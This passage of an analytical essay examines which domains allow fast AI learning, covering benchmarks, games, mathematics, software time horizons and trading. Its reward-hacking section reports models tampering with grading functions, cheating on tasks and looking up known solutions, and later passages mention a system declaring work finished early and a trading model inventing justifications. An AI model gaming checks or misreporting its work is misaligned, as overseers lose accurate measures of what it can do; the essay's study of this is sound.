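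Four submissions are a very small sample, and METR's staff were outsiders to the projects. For a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, so METR measured the models against that baseline. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The newest model dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

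The follow-up also tests the verifier's law more fairly than the history of benchmarks does, because the tasks stay the same and only the judge changes. Scores rose about ten percentage points a year faster when automatic tests judged the work than when maintainers did, a difference in the direction the law predicts. METR considers the evidence weak, though, and the difference shrinks to four points, well within the margin of error, if one counts only models that led the field at release.

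Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR found that tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one of the 27 issues in its sample.

Training can also exploit flaws in the score. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including shortcuts the developer never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an early case, a simulated body being trained to walk instead learned to slide along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator.

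Leading models do this too. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a checking step or tampering with the function that graded the work. The rate at which models took a shortcut ranged from 0% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports much higher rates elsewhere. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by a later Claude model at a set of coding problems. The auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. These percentages measure different behaviour on different tasks, so they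 don't show a trend.

Whether more capable models cheat more is unclear. Rogero cites two studies that generally found they do, each with one developer's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. He finds general agreement, however, that tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating. He also reports that models with a clean record on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. If a system trains on tasks so hard that honest attempts almost never succeed, a shortcut may supply most of the reward, and training will strengthen it.

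### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists who study human experts arrived at much the same conditions. One of their standard cases is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid fever before the symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and he was always right because he carried the infection from one patient to the next on his hands. He got plenty of feedback, all of it consistent, but it led him to a false conclusion.

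The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the case to introduce the idea of a "wicked" learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" one, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the action that caused it. Hogarth and colleagues later made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

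The same definition covers a machine that trains in one setting and is used in another. A rule change, an inaccurate simulator and a score that rewards shortcuts all create a systematic mismatch between the two settings. Survivorship does too, as Hogarth and colleagues illustrate with entrepreneurs. Failed founders disappear from view, so anyone who learns from the companies that remain will overestimate the chance of success.

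More data averages out noise, but more data from a mismatched setting only reinforces the wrong lesson. Rogero mentions a model that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places, and more scans from the original hospitals would not have fixed that.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The first is an environment of "high validity", with stable links between cues a person can observe and what happens next. The second is enough practice in that environment, with rapid and unequivocal feedback. A fire commander can learn the signs that a burning building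 gives before it collapses. Poker also qualifies despite its luck, because good bets reliably pay off over time. Kahneman and Klein put the validity of predictions about individual stocks at roughly zero, since the price would already reflect any useful public information.

Machines can use weaker cues than people can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements, mostly in medicine and psychology, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas' advantage was largest where cues were weak, because a formula can detect a faint pattern and apply it more consistently than people do. Many of the formulas' predictions were still wrong.

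A system can be superhuman in a noisy domain without being very good at it, because the best humans are barely better than chance. This makes the mastery claim easier to satisfy in such domains, but also less impressive. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for using a formula include a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete, and the formula's consistency cannot make up for the lack of these.

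### A wait that learning can't shorten

Drug trials meet several of the conditions well. Human biology hardly changes from year to year, and researchers fix the measure of success in advance. But the trials are slow, as the trial of rentosertib shows. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *AI Meets IPF*, a post by researchers at its developer, Insilico Medicine, AI found both the biological target and the molecule.

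In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large study that normally comes before approval. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports. More computing power would not bring the result forward, because the trial measures how much lung capacity patients lose over 52 weeks.

Researchers can shorten the wait by accepting weaker evidence. An earlier trial, with 71 patients, measured lung capacity after only 12 weeks. AJMC, a medical news site, reports that patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres on average (95% confidence interval 11 to 186), while those on placebo lost 20 (95% confidence interval for the change −116 to 76). The intervals overlap. Liver toxicity was also among the most common reasons for stopping treatment. More patients would narrow the intervals,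 but a 12-week trial can't show what a year of treatment does.

The delay matters most when each attempt has to build on the last. If ten versions of a drug each depended on the previous version's year-long trial, the series would take more than ten years even if an AI system designed each version in a minute. Faster learning could still help by improving the designs so that fewer versions are needed.

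Other weaknesses are easier to work around. A single click provides little information about an advertisement, but a large platform can average over millions of them. Where success is rare, a curriculum that starts with easier tasks helps. Counting the conditions a domain meets is therefore misleading, because one missing condition that nobody can work around may matter more than several that developers can.

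The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that a person has chosen the theorem to be proved, that advertisers learn from real users, and that traders and investors practise mostly on recorded prices, which don't react to their orders. Short-term trading gives feedback about as quickly as advertising does, but its patterns are harder to detect and tend to disappear once competitors find them.

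| Condition | Chess | Theorem proving | Software with tests | Online advertising | Short-term trading | Long-term investing | Drug trials | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Fast feedback | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Scalable checking | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | no |
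| Low noise | yes | yes | partly | partly | no | no | partly | no |
| Continuous reward | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cheap attempts | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Mix of successes and failures | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Few possible moves | yes | no | no | partly | yes | partly | no | no |
| Stable rules | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | yes | no |
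| Affordable mistakes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Practice matches reality | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | no | partly | no |
| Score hard to game | yes | yes | no | no | partly | partly | partly | no |

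## How fast did AI pass human experts in games, mathematics and software?

AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to pass the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. That earlier program had trained for several months. Silver and colleagues trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, over 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

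People had been writing Go programs since the late 1960s, but for decades the programs lost to ordinary amateurs. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, brought them up to the level of strong amateurs. It judges a move by playing out many possible continuations and counting how often they end in a win. AlphaGo added neural networks and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. Master won its 60 games the following winter, so programs that had taken nearly half a century to match professionals clearly surpassed them in less than another year.

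Chess programs were already beating the best human players when AlphaZero learned the game in 2017. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how to program a computer for chess in 1950. IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by the mid-2000s programs on ordinary computers were beating the best players regularly. These earlier programs relied on fast search and human-written rules for judging positions. Because humans were no longer useful opponents, DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a leading conventional program.

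AlphaZero overtook Stockfish four hours into a nine-hour training run of 44 million games. It won 28 games of their first 100-game match and drew the rest. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played with too little memory and a rigid limit of one minute per move. DeepMind then arranged a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

AlphaGo Zero's three days became a standard example in the dispute between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over how sudden an AI takeoff would be. However, the three days include only the time spent training the system.

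### Games that took longer

AI took years to pass human players across researchers' standard set of 57 Atari games, even though these games can update the score many times a minute. In 2013, DeepMind presented a network that learned to play several Atari games from the screen image. By 2015, an improved version reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of 49 games, after about 38 days' worth of play on each. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before earning any points. Random play almost never gets that far, so the network had no rewards to learn from.

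DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games only in 2020. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, more than 40 years of continuous play. The tester who set that benchmark had practised each game for about two hours, so Agent57 had matched a competent player but not necessarily an expert.

StarCraft was also hard because a player chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so a program that starts with random moves seldom finds a sensible plan. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which already put it above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of training against a league of its own variants, it ranked above 99.8% of ranked players in 2019, nine years after researchers began holding tournaments for StarCraft programs. DeepMind never showed that AlphaStar could reliably beat the world's best players, so it doesn't count as superhuman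 in the sense used here. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat the reigning world champions that year, but in a version of the game with only 17 of its more than 100 characters. It had trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

NetHack is harder still for a learner that starts from nothing. Each game generates a new dungeon, a single mistake can end the game, and winning takes tens of thousands of moves. At a 2021 competition, hand-written programs beat the neural networks, and no entry came close to finishing the game. On BALROG, a 2024 set of games for testing language models, the best models got less than 2% of the way through NetHack.

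Language models have since become much better at shorter games they haven't seen before. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by trying things. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model, Astra, scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's previous model had scored 7.8%. OpenAI ran Astra with two changed settings, which may explain part of the jump.

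### Mathematics

The first theorem-proving program dates from 1956. Language models came much later, and in 2021 the best of them solved only about 7% of MATH, a set of problems from American school competitions. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is harder than the olympiads, whose contestants are still at school. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest at MIT, where about forty excellent maths undergraduates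 and subject experts formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the combined score of all eight. This is only rough parity, since the time limit was short and many questions fell outside a given team's specialities.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to a September 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, from later in 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, from early 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems.

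These scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven that were also faulty. Before then, a model could answer a faulty problem correctly and be marked wrong. If no model could have scored on any of those 19 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved roughly 60% of the sound ones, compared with the published 38%. The rise to 97.6% is still large, but some of it came from fixing the test. "Automatic" checking also depends on a lot of human work. Experts had written and vetted every answer, yet 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark needed fixing or removing.

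OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see many of the problems. On the first version of Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, one would expect the opposite, though with so few problems the difference may be chance.

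Open problems in mathematics have no answer key. The blogger Benjamin Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven "Millennium" problems with a million-dollar prize. Formally validating the result could take several years. By October, Todd adds, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. OpenAI's announcement of Astra included two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

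Bigger results followed. In late October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean. In November the Riemann hypothesis, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with the help of AI. On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

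### Did automatic checking teach these systems mathematics?

The finished refutation passed Lean's check, so the proof is correct, but this doesn't show that Lean or any other verifier supplied the rewards that trained the model. A laboratory could train a model on graded answers to ordinary maths problems, have it write a proof in English and translate the result into Lean afterwards.

Google DeepMind has been fairly open about an earlier system, AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad together with a geometry program. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning on tens of millions of problems stated in Lean's language, with Lean checking every proof. During the Olympiad, it kept training on variants of the problem it was trying to solve and took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepSeek also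 published the reward rules for its reasoning model.

The leading laboratories disclose much less about their newest models. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much reinforcement learning it used or what share of that relied on automatic checks. It published the prime-gap proofs with an abridged record of the model's reasoning, which shows how the model found the proofs but not how it learned to find them. The speed of progress in mathematics fits the verifier's law, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers probably contributed a lot, though nobody outside the laboratories can say how much.

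### Measuring software by how long it takes people

Programming contests are the easiest kind of software work to check, because hidden test cases determine whether each submission is correct. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median contestant. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals, the main university programming championship, where the best human team solved 11.

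Contest problems take hours at most. To compare models on longer work, METR measures a time horizon. It pays skilled people to do a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how sharply that chance drops as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. If β were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works, and is unrelated to the effective horizon length in Cotra's forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the human times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer who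 doesn't know the project.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Soon afterwards models passed 16 hours, above which METR considered estimates unreliable with the tasks it had.

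Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update puts the time horizon of the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human working week, doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times the horizon of o3, which came out about 17 months before GPT-6 Astra.

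The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January suite and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this kind of uncertainty in the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

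The same proportional increase in the time horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This would have made some earlier progress look faster than it was, but it doesn't affect growth from hours to days.

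METR's update also included tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The largest reported gap is between benchmarks and everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated time horizons on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the benchmark estimates from an index of other tests, but only a very large error in that step would remove a thirtyfold gap.

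### Months of work on easy-to-verify software

AI does far better on some software tasks than on the ones METR measures. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt's essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, looked at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's, and possibly more than 100 times, compared with the factor of four he had expected.

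Part of Greenblatt's evidence came from his own trials. He gave an AI system two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. In each, the system produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work almost entirely on its own. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects and fell short in others. The code was poor, with bugs and missing features, and the system tended to declare the work finished too early, so Greenblatt had to prompt it to continue.

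He also tried the same set-up on an AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised heavily. It was just as easy to check, but the system made only between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress, because it was bad at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue. (What easy-to-verify skill is worth to AI research as a whole is a separate matter.)

The factor of 20 is a judgement based on these trials and a few other demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost unaided. It isn't a fitted measurement like METR's. Greenblatt's range for the horizon on these tasks ran from one month to several years.

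### Why checking helps twice

Greenblatt argues that the gap exists because easy checks help at two stages. During training, the developer can use them to reward success automatically. The finished system can then use the same kind of check as it works. It writes tests, changes the program, sees what fails and tries again. A bad decision does little harm if a failed test soon exposes it, but without such a check it may stay in the work to the end.

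He distinguishes tasks that the AI can check for itself, tasks that only the developer can check, and tasks that are hard for anybody to check. He thinks AI does much better on the first group than on the second, and that the gap between the second and the third is smaller. If he is right, most of the advantage on these projects comes from checking during the work, not from training. That complicates the mastery claim, because fast feedback can let a system finish a huge job without making it more skilled, and the advantage disappears on a job that has no tests.

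Another explanation is that these projects are easy to split up. Someone rewriting an existing program can pick one failing test, see what the original does in that case, change the new version to match and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Many people working in turn, each for a few days, could finish the project this way without any of them understanding the whole. The AI system might then have a horizon of days and complete the project by doing hundreds of such pieces. For this reason, METR excludes work that splits trivially, and it treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

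Splitting the work into pieces also explains the weaknesses of the results. Strangers who each took over from the last would probably write code that passes the tests, fails where there are no tests and is hard to maintain, which is close to what Greenblatt got. He broadly accepts the point but replies that a system able to do week-long pieces could still get a great deal done. Software with many interacting parts or difficult algorithms can be easy to test but hard to build piece by piece. If AI did poorly on such software, splitting would be a better explanation than easy testing.

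Greenblatt also predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these easy-to-check tasks would reach years or even decades, while the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. METR's November figure isn't a direct test of this, because it covers a different mix of tasks. Multiplying a horizon of one working week on METR's tasks by 20 gives about five months, and reaching two years takes a factor of 100. So the prediction holds only if the gap between the two sets of tasks was at the high end of his range from the start or has widened since.

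### What forecasters expected

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. The largest misses were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more optimistic than most of his fellow panellists. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the test problems between those two results, so the 94% somewhat overstates the miss. The 40% came before the corrections and already beat his 2026 forecast a year early.

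Forecasts about open problems were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast date for AI to solve something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had assumed that a model might do very well on hard problems with known answers and still lack the insight to solve new ones.

In a survey of predictions for 2025 reviewed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Progress in 2026 was more surprising. In May of that year, traders in the prediction site Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by December. Some of them may have allowed for faulty problems in the benchmark, which Epoch AI later repaired.

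Todd gives two reasons for his errors. After progress sped up in 2024, he hedged between the faster trend and a return to the slower one. He also misread low scores. On the curve that benchmarks usually follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model at 5% may be only a few steps from 50%.

The worst underestimates were in domains where a program can check the answer, although a handful of forecasts can't prove a pattern. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, he predicted that models would score 23% by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year earlier. Forecasters came closer on workplace use. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

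### What the short training runs inherited

All the quick successes had fixed rules, attempts that took few resources, and results that a program could judge. Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack also have these features, but they were not among the quick successes because a beginner at either game almost never succeeds. In Go and chess, self-play provided opponents that a beginner could beat half the time. Recordings of human games gave AlphaStar some initial skill at StarCraft, and pretraining on human text does the same for models in mathematics and software.

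The dates below are approximate. "First attempts" means the first serious programs of any kind, including those that didn't learn.

| Domain | First attempts | Level with experts | Clearly ahead | Final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1950s | 1997 | mid-2000s | AlphaZero: 9 hours, 44 million games |
| Go | late 1960s | 2016 | 2017 | AlphaGo Zero: 3 days, 4.9 million games |
| 57 Atari games | 2013 | 2020, against a games tester | not tested | Agent57: nearly 80 billion frames |
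| StarCraft | 2010 | 2019 | not shown | AlphaStar: 44 days, after imitating people |
| Mathematics | 1956 | 2025, in timed contests | autumn 2026, on many open problems | not disclosed |
| Software | 2021, for language models | 2025, in contests | only on some easily tested work | not disclosed |

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers drew on a tree search method from 2006, a type of very deep network that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015, Google's specialised chips, and their experience building earlier versions of AlphaGo. Those versions had shown which designs worked, so the three-day training run could start with a nearly finished method.

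Language models relied on even more earlier human work. People wrote the mathematics and code that the models first learned to predict. Lean's developers began work in 2013, and volunteers then spent years translating known mathematics into Lean. Programmers had written test suites for their own use long before anyone trained a model on them. Because this work was already done, the last stretch was short. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and two years later models had nearly exhausted Tier 4 of FrontierMath.

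Mathematics and software also shared most of their development cost, because one model, Astra, both writes proofs and programs, and the same pretraining and reinforcement learning methods underlie both abilities.

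## Is profit and loss a good teaching signal?

The first argument for training AI on markets is that nobody has to design or judge the reward. JonLuca adds that a language model can write a fluent, logical explanation of why a share should rise, but it earns nothing unless the share does rise. Critics often complain that language models sound right without being right, and he thinks training on markets directly addresses that weakness.

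He also thinks prices hold information that text lacks. A share price combines what many people with money at stake believe about interest rates, demand, regulation and the quality of a company's managers. News articles mostly explain events afterwards, while prices are predictions. An article can report that a company is exposed to China, but only the price quantifies how much that matters. Tomorrow's prices also can't already be in the training data, unlike the questions in a fixed benchmark.

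Some practical experience supports him. WildML's blog post *Building AI Trading Systems* reports successful trading with reinforcement learning. Someone who trains a model only to predict prices must still decide how far ahead to predict, when to sell and how to handle orders that arrive late. A system trained on profit in a good simulator can learn all of this together. The blogger admits that getting this to work took a lot of tricks and that a simpler method might have done as well.

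Profit and loss is as objective and quick a reward as JonLuca says. But it measures how a trade turned out, and a learner needs to know whether the decision behind it was good.

### How long skill takes to show

Traders usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns. If the returns above that rate average μ per period, with standard deviation σ, and a year has *q* periods, the yearly figure is

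$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}$$

Nobody knows a strategy's true Sharpe ratio, so traders estimate it from past returns. An estimate from *y* years of returns is typically off by about 1/√*y*, as Bailey, Borwein and colleagues explain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014). The evidence that a strategy is better than nothing, counted in standard errors, is therefore

$$t \approx SR \times \sqrt{y}$$

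Reaching two standard errors, a level that a worthless strategy passes about 2% of the time, takes 4/SR² years.

| True Sharpe ratio | Time to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2 months |
| 10 | 2 weeks |

*How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data to meet a stricter standard of 99.9% confidence.

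Checking prices more often reveals almost nothing more about whether a fund chose well. If a fund holds the same shares all year, its return depends only on the first price and the last, even if a new price is available every second. The prices in between mainly show how much the value of the shares fluctuated.

More independent decisions do help. Suppose a strategy has an edge of 0.01% per trade, while the result of a single trade typically varies by 1%. Telling that edge from zero takes about

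$$n \approx 4\left(\frac{1\%}{0.01\%}\right)^2 = 40{,}000$$

independent trades. (The factor was 8 when comparing two policies, because both sides of that comparison were uncertain.) At one trade a day, 40,000 trades take about 160 years. At a thousand a day, they take 40 days. Each trade supplies less than 0.0001 bits of information about whether the edge exists, compared with up to one bit for an attempt at a maths question of the right difficulty.

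Errors partly cancel over many updates, so a training run doesn't have to reach two standard errors before every update. But it can't extract more evidence than the trades contain.

Some traders make enough independent decisions to learn from their profits and losses. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012), in *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, studied one month of trading in a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The 31 high-frequency traders made over $29 million, with an average Sharpe ratio of 9.2. Virtu Financial, which earns the small gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, lost money on only one of 1,238 days, according to Themis Trading's *12 Facts From The Virtu S-1 That You May Have Missed* (2014). Around half of its roughly three million trades a day made no profit. A day's total was strong evidence about the strategy, even though any single trade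 was almost none.

Useful feedback therefore comes quickly when a firm quotes prices to other traders or exploits brief price gaps between exchanges, and probably when it splits up large orders, at least if it handles many of them. When a firm chooses a few dozen shares to hold for months, or bets on interest rates or the direction of the whole market, prices arrive quickly but useful feedback does not. Strategies that trade thousands of shares over hours or days fall somewhere between.

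In the fastest kinds of trading, however, much of the profit comes from equipment. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) followed 16 high-frequency firms across 25 Swedish shares for five years. The fastest firms earned much more in total than the others but no more per krona traded. They judged trades no better but reached more of the good ones first. When the exchange offered faster connections, the firms that moved up the speed ranking did better. A learning system can't acquire a faster connection by trying different actions, and a large neural network is slow to run. WildML observes that many high-frequency models are simple for this reason. The feedback is best where a large model has the least time to run, although Baron and colleagues found that only about half of the firms competed near the limit of speed.

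### Training a language model on returns

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested training a language model directly on market returns. Each day the eight-billion-parameter model read a news summary and chose Chinese shares. Its reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the Chinese market index. The training data ran from July 2024 to June 2025, and the test covered the following four months.

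On Chinese shares the trained model returned 37.6%, against 32.6% for the same model without training. On American shares, which it had not trained on, it returned 12.6%, against 16.9% for the untrained model. Another AI model scored how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together, and the average score on Chinese shares fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to favour shares that had done well during training and to invent justifications for them.

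The returns are weak evidence either way. The two models' Sharpe ratios on Chinese shares were 3.0 and 2.8, and a Sharpe ratio estimated over four months is typically off by about 1.7. Both models traded in the same market, so part of the error cancels in the comparison, but four months is still a single short sample. The fall in the reasoning score is more convincing because it depends much less on how the market happened to move.

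To address this, Sun and colleagues scale the reward by the reasoning score. A profit counts in full or more when the reasoning is sound and for as little as half when it isn't, while a loss counts for up to double. The new model kept its gains in China and returned 15.3% in America, better than the model trained on returns alone but still below the untrained one. Its reasoning score rose to 0.97, as expected, since it was trained on that score. The method also loses some of the appeal of using profit as a reward, because an AI judge now has to grade the answers.

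Profit can also mislead when a strategy's losses are rare but severe. Harvey and Liu (2013) caution in *Backtesting* that some strategies have high Sharpe ratios because they make small, steady gains and occasionally suffer a very large loss. Selling insurance against a market crash is one example. Until the crash comes, a learner would receive a nearly perfect reward for taking a risk that the score doesn't measure.

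### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Waiting years for live results is impractical, so developers use backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have done on past prices. A computer can run thousands of them in an afternoon. This seems to restore the fast feedback, but it creates a problem of selection. If someone tries *N* independent strategies that are all worthless and keeps the best, its Sharpe ratio over *y* years of data will be about

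$$SR_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{0.42\,z(1/N)+0.58\,z(0.37/N)}{\sqrt{y}}$$

where *z*(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above average that a random draw from the bell curve exceeds with probability *p*. For 1,000 strategies and five years of data, the result is about 1.45. On new data, the same strategy should earn a ratio of zero. Bailey and colleagues point out that 45 tries on five years of data are enough to produce a false ratio of 1.

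Backtest overfitting means choosing or tuning a strategy until it fits chance patterns in one stretch of historical data. Bailey and colleagues show that when past price movements affect later ones, an overfitted strategy loses money on average. Training a neural network on past prices carries the same risk, but it is harder to correct for, because training adjusts millions of numbers to fit the data and nobody can say how many strategies that amounts to.

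The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects for the number of tries. It is the probability

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3 SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

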